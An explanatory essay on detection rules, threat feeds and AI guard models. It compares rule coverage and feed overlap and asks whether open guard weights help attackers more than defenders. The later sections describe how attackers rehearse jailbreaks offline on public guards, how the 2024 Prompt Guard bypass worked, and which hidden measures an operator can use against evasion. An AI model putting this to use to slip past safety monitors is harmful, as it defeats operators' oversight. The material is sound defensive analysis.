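Community rules help catch real intrusions, but nobody knows what share, because nobody has a complete list of intrusions to check them against. Researchers have instead counted the rules that helped analysts find incidents. Threat feeds are regularly updated lists of hostile addresses, domains and file fingerprints. Researchers have measured how much these lists overlap, and the overlap is so small that even the most expensive feeds may miss most of the activity their sellers promise to track.

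### Which rules detect intrusions

Vermeer and colleagues studied a company that runs a security operations centre, a team of analysts who investigate alerts for its customers. The centre logged 62 million alerts over nine years. The study covers 130,000 rules. The company wrote about 3% of them, and the rest came from paid sets by Emerging Threats and Cisco, so the study can't show how well free rules would work alone.

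Of the 130,000 rules, 85% never raised an alert, and 672 rules (0.5%) raised 80% of all alerts. Analysts thought 1.2% of the alerts were worth a closer look and grouped them into about 150,000 incidents. About 9% of these incidents posed a real risk, and 106 were successful break-ins. Only 89 of the 672 noisiest rules ever featured in an investigation.

A rule that never fires may still be worth keeping, because it may cover an attack that nobody has tried on those networks yet. For this reason, the company's rule writers rarely deleted old rules. One of them pointed out that an attacker could go back to an old version of a tool.

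The company's own rules did better than the ones it bought. They appeared in 27% of the incidents that analysts did not dismiss as false alarms. On average, 74% of the incidents involving one of its own rules were genuine, compared with 68% for Emerging Threats and 65% for Cisco. These figures are generous because they count incidents that the analysts marked as "not interesting" as genuine. The company, which Vermeer and colleagues identify as Fox-IT, also employs the analysts who assigned the labels. Still, its rule writers had an advantage over any outside supplier because they knew what threatened their customers and heard from the analysts when a rule failed. An operator that writes policies for its own guard model has the same advantage.

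Only 63 of about 115,000 distinct detection patterns appeared in more than one supplier's rules. Two rules can detect the same attack with different patterns, so this figure alone doesn't prove that the rule sets cover different attacks. An experiment by Asad and Gashi, described by Vermeer and colleagues, is better evidence. Asad and Gashi compared free and paid rules on part of a university network, where Snort's rules and the free Emerging Threats rules mostly raised different alerts. A site that pays for one supplier's rules can therefore gain coverage by adding another supplier's free ones.

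### New rules, old rules and noise

In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues (2025) examined a centre that uses free rules along with paid ones and its own. They followed two of its customers, a large educational institution and a medium-sized IT company, for 390 days. The centre reported 42 incidents in that time, and it counted an incident only if at least one step of an attack succeeded.

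| Kind of rule | What it looks for | Incidents it helped to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | A look-up of a suspicious domain name | 32 |
| Content | A pattern inside the traffic | 17 |
| Threshold | Many similar events in a short time | 7 |
| Address | Contact with a suspicious address | 4 |
| Other | | 3 |

The numbers add up to more than 42 because several kinds of rule can detect the same incident. Domain rules probably lead partly because of where the sensors were placed. At the educational institution, more than 90% of the monitored traffic was domain look-ups, so rules that search the content of other traffic had little to search.

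Rules less than eight days old helped to detect seven of the incidents, and no older rule helped with four of those. The centre would have missed at least those four if every rule had reached it 30 days late, as Snort's do for registered users. Vermeer and colleagues found a similar pattern at Fox-IT, where new in-house rules helped to detect the most incidents in their first few weeks.

Old rules mattered even more. Ten of the 42 incidents set off only rules that nobody had updated for more than two years, and in one case for more than nine. One of these rules, last changed in 2014, was written for Zeus, malware that finds its control server by trying long series of random-looking domain names. Most of the names don't exist, so the rule detects repeated failed look-ups of names with that structure. It caught different malware that used the same method.

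With only 42 incidents, the true share that depends on a rule less than eight days old could be anywhere from 3% to 23%, and the share that depends on a rule more than two years old could be anywhere from 12% to 40%. Even so, a centre would have missed some intrusions if it had stopped updating its rules or deleted its old ones. The same probably applies to a guard model's training data, since an attacker can reuse an old jailbreak after developers remove it from the data.

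No customer told the centre of a missed incident, so it believes it missed none in the systems it monitored. The lack of reports is weak evidence, because customers can report only the intrusions they notice, and a funded adversary may get in unnoticed.

The 42 incidents came with about 30 million alerts, or roughly 700,000 per incident. The analysts did not see all of them, because the centre had silenced some noisy rules, but the researchers still counted those rules' alerts. Much of the noise came from rules that looked for something merely associated with attacks. One rule raised an alert whenever a program identified itself to a website by the default name for software written in the Go programming language. Some malware does this, but so do many ordinary programs.

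An analyst at the centre removed most of this noise by rewriting some of the noisiest rules. Some new versions, for example, fired only when an attack succeeded, or at most once a minute for each attacker. In 27 days of live use, the new versions raised 167,245 fewer alerts than the old ones, a drop of 98%. On a public set of recorded attacks, they still caught every kind of successful attack that the originals caught.

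Teuwen and colleagues compared six groups of rules, each for similar threats. In three groups, the rules that matched a broader pattern caused significantly more unnecessary work. Axelsson had warned of this problem in 1999.

### What is in a threat feed

A detection rule can describe a method of attack, but an entry in a threat feed usually identifies a single address, domain or file. Attackers can easily replace these, so a feed is useful only if it lists them early and covers enough of them. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues defined measures of both and applied them to 47 address feeds and 8 feeds of malware fingerprints. They collected the feeds every hour, mostly between December 2017 and July 2018.

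Their simplest comparison is the share of feed A that is missing from feed B:

Diff(A, B) = |A \ B| / |A|

Suppose feed A has 1,000 addresses, feed B has 10,000, and they share 100. Then 90% of A's addresses are missing from B, and 99% of B's are missing from A. A buyer who already has A would get 9,900 new addresses from B.

Coverage and accuracy are harder to measure because they require an independent list of what is truly hostile. Li and colleagues therefore calculate upper limits:

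coverage of A ≤ |A| / |A⁺|

accuracy of A ≤ |A \ A⁻| / |A|

Coverage is measured against A⁺, a set of indicators that should be in the feed, and accuracy against A⁻, a set that definitely should not. If a network of hijacked computers is known to use 10,000 addresses and a feed for it lists 500, the feed's coverage is at most 5%. If 25 of those 500 belong to harmless websites, the feed's accuracy is at most 95%.

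The researchers measured latency as the time between an indicator's first appearance in any feed and its appearance in a particular one. A feed that is always first has a latency of zero, even if attackers had been using an address for a month before the feed listed it. Latency therefore shows which feed is fastest but not whether any of them is fast enough.

Li and colleagues found that a few feeds overlapped a good deal but most did not, and that most indicators appeared in only one feed. Measurements two years apart gave consistent results. Feeds of the same type also differed greatly in size. Among those listing computers that scan the internet for weaknesses, one had 361,004 addresses and another had 1,572. A larger feed isn't necessarily better. The researchers point out that an address that has probed the whole internet for decades-old flaws is less useful to know about than one that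 somebody is using to try an unknown flaw on companies like yours.

### Does money buy coverage?

The paid sources in that study cost only $1,000 to $10,000 a year and mostly repackaged data from elsewhere. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) examined two of the most expensive providers, from a group that charges roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. These providers do their own research and promise to track advanced attackers. Their contracts forbid customers to share the data, so one of the researchers worked as an intern at a subscriber and analysed it there.

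Both providers claimed to track the same 22 attacker groups. The researchers matched the groups' various names and compared what each provider had published about them over six years. They also compared both providers with four open feeds, choosing ones that other lists often copy or that draw on published reports. This should have made overlap more likely.

| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Addresses used by the same 22 groups | 2.8% |
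| Domains used by the same 22 groups | 4.0% |
| Malware fingerprints from the same 22 groups | 2.5% |
| Provider 1's indicators that provider 2 also listed | 13% |
| Provider 2's indicators that provider 1 also listed | 1.3% |
| Indicators in the open feeds that either provider also listed | At most 13 of 187,996 |

A standard method for estimating the size of a hidden population turns these overlaps into rough estimates of coverage. Suppose both providers draw on the same pool of hostile indicators, and provider 2 is as likely to find the ones that provider 1 has found as any others. The share of provider 1's list that provider 2 also has, 13%, then estimates provider 2's coverage of the whole pool. By the same reasoning, provider 1 covers 1.3%. A customer who bought both would get

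1 − (1 − 0.13) × (1 − 0.013) ≈ 14%

The assumption is probably wrong in a way that makes coverage look too low. Each provider learns a lot from its own customers' networks. If one has mostly European customers and the other mostly Asian ones, they could see different parts of the same group's activity. At the extreme, each could list half of everything with no overlap. But a customer can't tell this case from one in which both providers miss nearly everything, because the providers keep their methods secret.

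The paid providers were also slow to list threats. When both listed the same indicator, the later one did so on average more than a month after the earlier one. This average is based on only 44 shared indicators, of which provider 1 listed 16 first and provider 2 listed 28 first. Li and colleagues treated an indicator as valid for 30 days, the period that several feeds use. If attackers abandon an address after 30 days, a listing that comes more than a month after the first does not protect the slower provider's customers. Paid providers were not clearly faster than free sources. Of the 13 indicators that appeared in both a paid provider's feed and an open feed, the paid provider listed five first.

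Almost nothing on the paid lists appeared in the open ones, so a small organisation that relies on free feeds because it can't afford $100,000 a year misses nearly everything on the paid lists. Paid feeds therefore provide different coverage, but nobody has shown that it is more complete. An organisation that wants more coverage has to combine sources, which is why defenders use an average of 7.7, according to a survey that Bouwman and colleagues cite. Each extra source brings its own false alarms.

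Many buyers of paid threat feeds care more about saving their analysts' time than about catching every threat. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals in the Netherlands and Japan who used paid feeds. Few worried about missed threats, and only three mentioned price. The interviewees wanted short, carefully chosen lists, with reports explaining what an alert meant. One head of a security team said a paid source had "negative value" because most of its alarms were false. Another interviewee, at a bank, had asked four providers about an attacker the bank was already watching. Two were right, one was completely wrong and one knew nothing.

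That bank could check the answers against its own observations, but most buyers can't. Bouwman and colleagues compare this to the market for used cars, where buyers who can't judge quality rely on price and reputation. The providers may not know their own coverage either, since they have no complete list of threats to check it against.

Sellers' detection rates deserve similar caution. If a company that sells add-on signatures for the free ClamAV scanner advertises a much higher detection rate, the figure is unverified until someone else tests the scanner with and without the add-on, using malware the seller did not choose. Testing for false alarms on ordinary files is just as important.

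### Why false alarms get fixed first

Rules also change after release, and complaints influence how. At Fox-IT, rules that had caused at least one false-alarm incident had their detection patterns changed 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.45 times for rules that had caused only genuine incidents. In a sample of 50 updates to the company's own rules, Vermeer and colleagues found that 36% made a rule narrower and 10% made one broader.

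Changes to public rules for searching computer logs have been more balanced. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) traced 6,859 rules from the volunteer project Sigma and from Splunk, a company that sells log-searching software. The detection logic of about 56% of the rules changed at least once. A language model, GPT-5, inferred the purpose of each change by comparing the versions before and after it. In Sigma, 41.3% of changes widened what a rule could catch, 30.2% reduced false alarms, and 12.0% did both. The purpose of the rest was unclear.

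Maintainers fixed false alarms in Sigma rules much faster than they widened the rules' coverage. The median gap was 32 days between consecutive false-alarm fixes to a rule and 125 days between consecutive widenings. Long and Evans suggest that false alarms appear soon after a rule goes into use and are fixed immediately, while maintainers can't widen coverage until somebody discovers a new threat.

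About 30% of Sigma rules alternated between the two kinds of change. A Splunk rule that looks for new administrator accounts switched repeatedly between a broad version, which could raise an alert on either of two suspicious events, and a narrow one, which required both. Its maintainers had no data from users to show which worked better.

### Exceptions that stay for years

Maintainers often silence a false alarm by adding an exception. Suppose a rule raises an alert when a program renames hundreds of files within a minute. A company's photo-sorting program does this every night, so an analyst adds an exception for any program called photosort.exe. Two years later, the company switches to another photo program but the exception remains, so any program named photosort.exe can still rename any number of files without raising an alert.

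In logical terms, a rule with a pattern W and exceptions E₁ to Eₙ raises an alert on an event x when

W(x) and not (E₁(x) or E₂(x) or … or Eₙ(x))

Unless somebody also widens W, every new exception leaves the rule's coverage unchanged or makes it smaller.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) measures how often changes to Sigma rules narrow them, using Long and Evans's data on 8,234 changes to detection logic over nine years. It counts a change as a narrowing if it added exceptions without adding conditions for the rule to match. There were 1,642 narrowings and 304 changes in the opposite direction, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exceptions ever changed, 481 ended up with more exceptions than they started with and 37 with fewer.

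This is consistent with Long and Evans's finding that widening is the most common kind of change. A rule can be widened to detect more one year and gain exceptions the next, so more exceptions don't mean that Sigma as a whole catches less. The study measures the build-up of exceptions, which rose from less than 0.1 per rule in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026.

To find out how long exceptions last, the researchers had to allow for recent ones, which nobody has had three years to remove. They used the Kaplan-Meier method from medical statistics. At each moment when somebody removes an exception, the method divides the number removed, d, by the number still under observation, n. The estimated share that survives to time t is the product of all the terms up to then:

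S(t) = ∏ (1 − d/n)

An exception that is 18 months old counts towards the sample for its first 18 months and then drops out. By this method, 89.9% of exceptions were still in force after one year and 86.7% after three. About half of all removals came within six months.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest a plausible reason. Analysts usually review a rule because it has raised an alert, and an exception stops those alerts, which removes the usual reason for a review. Someone is responsible for adding an exception when the noise appears, but no one is responsible for removing it later. Whoever removes it also needs to know why it was added and whether anything still depends on it.

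The researchers found no sign that maintainers review an exception sooner when it applies to the only rule covering an attack technique, as they would if they weighed the risks. Only 71 exceptions applied to such rules, though, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

One rule in the study looks for programs that load a Windows component used for making backups, which ransomware also uses. Of the rule's 27 exceptions, 24 were still in force in April 2026 and the other three had only been respelled. In October 2022, its maintainers exempted everything in the standard folders for installed programs and included a note asking users to replace this exemption with the exact programs they run. The exemption was unchanged three and a half years later, and it applies for anyone who installs the rule without reading the note.

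A third of the exceptions based on a file's name or location add little risk because they apply only to protected system folders, so an attacker needs administrator rights to exploit them. But 64.1%, including the exception for photosort.exe, apply to any program that has the right name or is in a folder that ordinary users can write to.

The counts are approximate. A manual check confirmed 83% of the changes that the software classed as narrowing, but one researcher did all the labelling and couldn't decide on 22.5% of the sample. The method misses some narrowing, such as when a maintainer replaces two specific exceptions with one broad one. It also doesn't detect when a maintainer who adds an exception extends an existing list of things to watch for, so some of the 1,642 changes may have widened a rule as well. These errors could shift the ratio somewhat but are unlikely to account for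 a gap of more than five to one.

### Could a guard model narrow in the same way?

Developers of guard models face the same uneven pressure. Users may complain when the guard blocks a harmless question, but attackers will not report the prompts that get through. If developers retrain mainly in response to complaints, each round adds harmless examples that resemble attacks, and the guard learns to allow more prompts similar to them. This is a prediction based on the record of detection rules. The guard studies described so far followed a model for months at most, which is too short to see this effect build up.

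A policy-following guard comes closest to Sigma, because its exceptions are written down. An operator might add a line that allows questions about picking locks from trainee locksmiths. Anyone can claim to be one, just as anyone can name a program photosort.exe, but the operator can at least find the line in the policy. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose giving each exception a review date, which would work just as well in a written policy. In a guard with fixed categories, the exceptions are harmless training examples, which an operator with only the weights can't read or remove.

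Unlike rule maintainers, developers can test for narrowing by running old attacks against every new version, as Sangfor does. If a project applied Sangfor's limit of a 5-point drop but compared each version only with the one before it, a guard could lose 4 points on an old jailbreak in each of five updates, 20 points in total, and pass every time. Comparing each new score with the best earlier score would catch the decline by the second update.

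## Does publishing a detector help attackers more than defenders?

Publishing a guard model helps attackers more when operators all run the same unchanged copy and its maker is slow to fix faults. Keeping it closed offers limited protection, because attackers have long tested their attacks on closed detectors too. Operators who use a public guard can recover much of the lost protection by adding defences that attackers can't download.

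### Rehearsal in private

An attacker who downloads a guard model can test prompts on it for weeks without anyone seeing the failures. On a vendor's service, the same failures could get the attacker's account banned. A prompt that passes may also work at every service that runs the same weights. If a jailbreak costs $1,050 to develop and works at 100 services, the attacker pays $10.50 per service.

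Attackers may also find flaws in a closed model by studying a similar open one, out of sight of the closed model's provider, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). OpenAI describes part of its own monitor as similar to the open model gpt-oss-safeguard, so a prompt that fools gpt-oss-safeguard might also fool that part.

Keeping a detector's workings secret does little to stop attackers from testing malware against it if anyone can buy it, as antivirus software shows. On 27 May 2025, US authorities working with Dutch and Finnish police seized four websites, including AVCheck. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas (*Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*), the sites sold tools for checking malware against antivirus products and for making it harder to detect. Investigators made undercover purchases and linked the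 services to known ransomware groups.

For more than a decade, criminals used four sites to test malware, according to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*. Such services cost between $15 and $1,000, depending on how many tests the customer wanted. The FBI connected one of the sites to at least 37 other investigations.

Antivirus makers mostly keep their detection methods secret, but they sell their products to anyone, so a criminal service can run them to test attacks. Publishing a guard model's weights makes testing even cheaper, because the attacker pays only for computing. It also gives the attacker the model's exact scores and internal calculations, which can make an automated search for a successful prompt much faster.

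The law professor Peter Swire argues in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) that hidden defences work best against a first attack and lose their value when attackers can probe them repeatedly with little effort. A detector that runs only on a vendor's server is therefore better protected than one that customers install, because the vendor can see the probing and stop it.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

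The best-known argument for openness comes from the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system. Only the key, a small secret that users can change, has to stay hidden. Security specialists now apply this principle well beyond ciphers. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but argue that relying on secrecy creates a false sense of security and leads to weaker designs over time.

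Users of a cipher can keep using it with the same keys even after an enemy learns how it works. A guard model has no key, so its operator has no smaller secret to rely on once an attacker gets the weights.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives two tests for a secret that a defence can reasonably depend on. The defender must be able to replace it easily, and an attacker must not be able to extract information about it by querying the system. A guard's weights fail the first test, because even Sangfor's fast process takes about 16 hours to produce a new version, which may share many of the old one's faults. They also do badly on the second, because each blocked prompt gives an attacker some information about the guard's decision boundary.

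Hall and colleagues also point out that people who know how a system measures something can change their behaviour to get a better score, so publishing the details can make the system less useful. They know of no good parallel in security research, but detection rules seem fairly close, since an attacker can read a public rule, including its exceptions, and avoid triggering it.

The principle is still useful for testing. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence, because a defence that survives such an attacker will also survive one who knows less. The developer of a closed guard can test it this way too, but outsiders can't check the results. Young could test ten guards from six organisations because their weights were public.

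### When openness helps both sides equally

The computer scientist Ross Anderson proved in 2002 that, under idealised conditions, openness helps attackers and defenders by exactly the same amount. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, starts from a standard result about large systems. After testers have spent t hours finding and removing faults, the failure rate E is roughly

E ≈ K/t

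where K depends on the system's initial quality. Suppose that keeping the system closed makes every fault λ times harder to find. Attackers then need λ times as long to find one. But the testers have also worked under this handicap, so their t hours were worth only t/λ. The two effects cancel out:

E ≈ K / (λ · t/λ) = K/t

If λ is 4, for example, 10,000 hours of closed testing remove only as many faults as 2,500 hours of open testing. More faults remain in the closed system, but each takes an attacker four times as long to find.

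The result assumes that testers find faults at random and that developers fix each one immediately. Makers of open guards often take months to release a new version, which favours attackers. Closing a guard also handicaps only outside attackers, because the vendor's staff can still study it with full access. Anderson argued that this matters little for ordinary commercial software, because thousands of outside testers soon do far more testing than the staff. That may not hold for guards when a company like OpenAI can use 700,000 GPU-hours to search for jailbreaks itself.

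Anderson also found that attackers have an advantage when a system has a very large number of rare faults. Suppose there are a million faults, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker will find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 faults, so the chance that the attacker's fault is among them is about 0.1%.

Guards seem to resemble Anderson's example, because people can phrase a harmful request in countless ways. But one repair to a guard can fix many related faults, as Peng and colleagues showed by retraining on variants of a single attack. Openness is therefore less dangerous than Anderson's example suggests when a guard's makers retrain it on whole families of attacks.

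### What outsiders found, and how long repairs took

The Core Rule Set for web firewalls shows how much work public fault-finding can involve. Its volunteers first ran a bug bounty, inviting outsiders to look for ways past the rules in return for prize money, but received no reports. One invited researcher asked why he should share a bypass with the project.

The second attempt produced more reports than the volunteers could handle. OWASP CRS's *What we learnt from our bug bounty program* (2023) describes a three-week contest in spring 2022. Yahoo paid the prizes, and the bounty company Intigriti recruited people who had already published ways around web firewalls. They sent 175 reports containing 511 separate attack examples. The volunteers had expected to handle about two findings a week. At that rate, 175 reports would have taken 20 months.

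They fixed the most serious faults, almost a dozen that could switch off part of the rule set, by September 2022. They fixed the rest by February 2023, apart from a handful that they judged out of scope or that other projects had to fix. Some of the researchers earned extra money for supplying fixes, which closed perhaps a third of the reports. Outsiders could supply these fixes only because they could read and edit the rules.

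The work delayed the project's next major version by a year and exhausted some developers. At one point, the volunteers thought only a handful of the examples still got past the rules, but when they retested all of them, about 50 did. A guard project that fixes faults one report at a time could also undercount its remaining faults unless it keeps every example as a permanent test.

Faults can also stay in public rules for years if nobody looks for them. The Core Rule Set's maintainers started the bounty partly because a severe fault from 2017 had gone unnoticed for several years, according to The Daily Swig's *Years-old WAF bypass flaw was discovered in June*. OWASP CRS's *CVE-2026-21876* (2026) records that an outsider reported another critical fault after the bounty, on 2 January 2026, and that the volunteers released a fix four days later. That fault had also been in the rules for years,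 although the volunteers found no evidence that attackers had used it.

Even a fast fix protects only the people who install it. The Core Rule Set's maintainers complained in 2023 that many Linux distributions hadn't adopted the repaired versions, despite public warnings. Attackers could read those warnings too, so publication may have helped them more than it helped users of the old versions.

Something similar happened with an open guard in July 2024. Days after Meta released the first Prompt Guard, a researcher at Robust Intelligence found a fault that let almost any malicious prompt through. The researcher reported it to Meta and on the project's public GitHub page, then wrote about it publicly, according to the security news site SC Media. Meta acknowledged the problem and was reportedly working on a fix. The OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024) mentions no actual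 harm.

According to Hugging Face, the next version came out on 29 April 2025, about nine months after the report. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* lists among the changes a new way of splitting text into tokens, designed to resist attacks. Outsiders had found the fault within days, but an operator who waited for the new version was exposed to a publicly described attack for most of a year.

Holding back the details until a fix was ready would probably have reduced this risk. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure of software flaws sped up attacks compared with limited disclosure. Hall and colleagues describe the usual compromise, in which the finder tells the developer privately and publishes after a delay. An open guard project therefore has good reason to have a private address for reports and a deadline for fixing the reported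 flaws.

### What an operator can keep private

An operator can keep secret how it uses a public guard. The table applies the two tests from Carlini and colleagues to four things the operator could withhold.

| Secret | Can the operator replace it quickly? | Can an attacker learn it by sending prompts? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Yes, in seconds | Yes, roughly | More false alarms if the threshold is lower |
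| Local fine-tune | In hours, plus testing | Partly | Repeating the work for every new version |
| Choice of second guard | Yes, if another is ready | Partly | Extra computing and false alarms |
| Rules for reviewing accounts | Yes | With difficulty, until the operator acts on them | Staff and stored conversations |

Keeping the threshold private probably gives the least protection. It can stop a prompt that barely passes at the default setting, but a funded adversary can keep improving a prompt on its own copy of the detector. Leong's tuned prompts scored like harmless ones, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also block much of the service's ordinary traffic.

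Fine-tuning gives each operator a slightly different guard, and the evidence that this helps comes mainly from image recognition. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) tested several secret settings for a small network that reads handwritten digits, so that a vendor could sell different versions and change the setting after an attack. *Sitatapatra* (2019) built a different key into each copy of an image classifier, which stopped inputs designed to fool one copy from fooling another. But an attacker who could observe a copy's inputs and outputs could still design new inputs to fool that copy.

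Leong's experiments suggest that the benefit of privately fine-tuning a guard could vary a lot. The joint attack on two versions of the same classifier stalled on 70% of prompts with one pair of versions but on only 30% with another. A private fine-tune should be harder to attack because the attacker has only the public version, but the operator can't tell in advance how much protection it will add.

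An operator may still want to fine-tune the public detector. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024) recommends fine-tuning on the operator's own data, and the computing can cost less than $20. The operator then has to test the result for new mistakes. Fault reports from others also become less useful, because a fault in the public version may not exist in the private one.

The evidence for adding a second guard is better. Llama Guard 3 flagged about three quarters of Leong's 49 tuned prompts, a small moderation model flagged 46, and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini flagged 41. gpt-4o-mini also wrongly flagged 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts. Leong found no strong evidence that the second model needs a different architecture, but four models were too few to rule it out. Whether the attacker has prepared for the second model may matter more than its design.

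It is therefore worth keeping the choice of second guard secret and changing it occasionally. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) compares a hidden defence to a covered pit on a path. Once one trespasser has found the pit, others can walk around it, unless the owner keeps digging new pits and filling in old ones.

A second guard with 8 billion parameters would cost about $80 per million prompts. It would also wrongly flag about 7,000 of every million harmless prompts if it had gpt-4o-mini's false positive rate. Cutting costs too far can disable the second guard without anyone noticing. When Leong limited three commercial reasoning models to 16 tokens, none returned a valid score in 100 attempts. If the operator's software treats an empty answer as "safe", such a guard lets everything through.

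Account monitoring is easier to keep secret. Swire compares surveillance to a hidden camera, which an intruder can pass many times without noticing, unlike a hidden pit. The operator looks for patterns across a user's conversations, so it may detect an attack even if no single prompt looks harmful.

A funded adversary can still keep much of its work out of the operator's records. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that attackers will use weaker open models with no safeguards as well as stronger, guarded commercial ones. They could give the most suspicious steps to the open models. Monitoring also requires the operator to store users' conversations and pay someone to review them, which a small service may be unable or unwilling to do.

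Account monitoring should work better with a private second guard. A prompt rehearsed on an exact copy of the operator's only guard may succeed the first time, leaving no failures to investigate. Suppose the operator adds a second guard that flags 75.5% of such prompts, as Llama Guard 3 did in Leong's test, and reviews any account after three flags in a row. If attempts were independent, 43% of attackers would trigger a review before they got a prompt through. Reviewing accounts after two flags would raise the figure to 57%. An attacker who learns from each failure would do better, and one who can open a new account for every attempt would never trigger a review.

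## Can shared data replace a vendor's telemetry?

Shared data can replace part of a vendor's telemetry. In network security, users already send in alerts and get better rules or blocklists in return. Jailbreaks are harder to share, and the main exchange for them includes only six large AI companies. An open guard project could still learn of many attacks from a modest number of operators if it acted on a single confirmed example instead of waiting for dozens.

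### Rules in exchange for alerts

Users of OPNsense, a free firewall, can get Emerging Threats' paid rules without paying. In return, according to OPNsense's *ET Pro Telemetry edition*, they have to let the firewall send its alerts to Proofpoint, which owns the rules. A firewall that stops meeting the licence conditions gets Emerging Threats' free rules instead.

Each alert includes the time, the ports and protocol, the rule that fired and the name of any website involved. The firewall leaves out the rest of the web address and masks the network's own IP addresses, so Proofpoint gets only the 45 from 192.168.1.45. Deciso, the company behind OPNsense, registers users but doesn't see their alerts, and Proofpoint receives the alerts without knowing whose they are.

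The firewall also reports which version of the rules it is running, so Proofpoint can tell when many users haven't installed an update. The publisher of an open guard can't. The alerts are less useful for finding new attacks, because a firewall sends one only when an existing rule matches. Proofpoint therefore learns which rules are noisy, but not which attacks got past every rule.

CrowdSec makes a free intrusion detection engine and collects attack reports from its users. When an engine detects an attack, its user can share the attacking IP address, the time, and the detection rule that fired. CrowdSec reported more than 300,000 active engines in November 2026, which sent over 60 million reports a day.

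According to CrowdSec's *Community Blocklist*, free users who regularly report attacks get 15,000 hostile addresses, chosen to match the kinds of attack they report. Other free users get at most 3,000, including some whose services see too few attacks for them to qualify as regular contributors. Paying customers get a list with no size limit and don't have to report anything. The company's full lists contain 50,000 to 350,000 addresses, so a regular contributor on the free plan gets between 4% and 30% of a full list.

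CrowdSec has several ways to stop false reports from getting innocent addresses blocked. It counts only reports from official scenarios that the user hasn't modified. It also weights them by how reliably the scenario indicates an attack, so 200 reports from a scenario with a confidence level of 1 out of 3 count as 50. It compares users' reports with those from its own honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract attackers. An address goes on the blocklist only if at least 50 engines on many different networks have reported it, each with at least six months of accurate reports.

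If a rented server costs $5 a month, running 50 engines for six months would cost an attacker $1,500. A funded adversary could easily pay that, but it would also have to spread the servers over many networks and file accurate reports the whole time.

These filters also remove attackers who choose their targets carefully. Most attackers that CrowdSec sees hit one or two machines and then disappear. The company leaves them off the shared list because other users are unlikely to encounter them. A funded adversary who used a new address for each victim would never appear on it. CrowdSec says its lists have no false positives and that 36% of the addresses on its high-threat list appear in no other source, but both claims come from the company itself.

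### What volunteers added during the pandemic

In March 2020, volunteers started the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to collect data on pandemic-related attacks and publish a free blocklist. More than 4,000 people and organisations joined within three months. But Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues found in *Helping hands* (2022) that only 47 members submitted hostile domains through the coalition's main channel, and that ten of them made 90% of the submissions. Most of the domains on the blocklist came from security companies.

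The administrators checked submitted domains with VirusTotal, which runs each one through 84 scanners. They listed a domain automatically if at least ten scanners flagged it and dropped it if fewer than four did. Volunteers had to review the rest by hand and probably couldn't keep up. Only 23 of the scanners flagged more than 5% of the domains on the list, so nearly half of those 23 had to flag a domain before the coalition would list it automatically.

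The check kept false alarms low. The researchers visited 250 newly listed domains and found three legitimate sites. But it also discarded most of the domains that volunteers submitted. About 5% reached the list, where they made up 1.2% of the entries. Only 2.6% of the listed domains contained a word related to the pandemic, a smaller share than contained "whatsapp".

Browser warning services, domain registrars or registries had acted against 58.4% of the listed domains before the coalition did. They had acted first against only 25.1% of the pandemic-related domains, so the list gave its users earlier or additional protection against the other three quarters. Quad9, a public service that blocks hostile domains, had at one point blocked only 30% of the domains on the list, but it blocked almost all of them after adopting the list in May 2020.

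Bouwman and colleagues draw three lessons from the coalition. Recruiting more members doesn't automatically produce more data. An open community needs a way to check large volumes of submissions. Existing defences adapt to new threats quite well, and a new community that duplicates them will usually be slower.

The coalition built a tool that let members check submissions themselves, but it arrived in June, after activity had peaked in late March. An open guard project would need such a tool from the start. If the project accepted a reported jailbreak only when several existing guards flagged it, it would discard the reports it needs most, those of jailbreaks that few or no guards catch.

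### What public threat records contain

Much of the threat data that organisations publish is simple and easy to copy. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, collected about 6 million records that ten public sources released between October 2014 and April 2023. The records use STIX, a standard format that can describe anything from a single file to an attacker's methods.

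The sources published an average of 2,063 distinct records a day, which is small compared with the more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs that the testing institute AV-TEST registers daily. About 72% of hostile web addresses appeared in the records no later than on VirusTotal, but malware fingerprints appeared much later. That delay matters because more than half of malware samples are active for only 24 hours.

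Jin and colleagues found that malware fingerprints and web addresses made up over 90% of the data. Only 0.09% of the indicators included a detection rule that software could use. More than half of the indicators were narrative reports, which somebody would have to read and convert. They also found incorrect information in 19% of the records about attackers.

People can apply one jailbreak technique to many different requests, so it is more like an attacker's method than an address. A public feed of jailbreaks could therefore have the same weakness, with many individual prompts and few descriptions of how they work. Sangfor needs both descriptions and examples to update its guard.

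### Closed schemes for child safety and terrorism

Companies share more sensitive material when they can control who receives it. Technology companies and financial institutions use the Lantern programme to warn each other about child sexual exploitation. They shared 983,602 signals in 2025, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. Of these, 574,702 were web addresses and 369,230 were hashes, short fingerprints that let a company recognise a file without receiving a copy. Another 32,729 were keywords and prompts for generative AI. The report doesn't count the prompts separately, but it shows that companies can share harmful prompts under a legal agreement.

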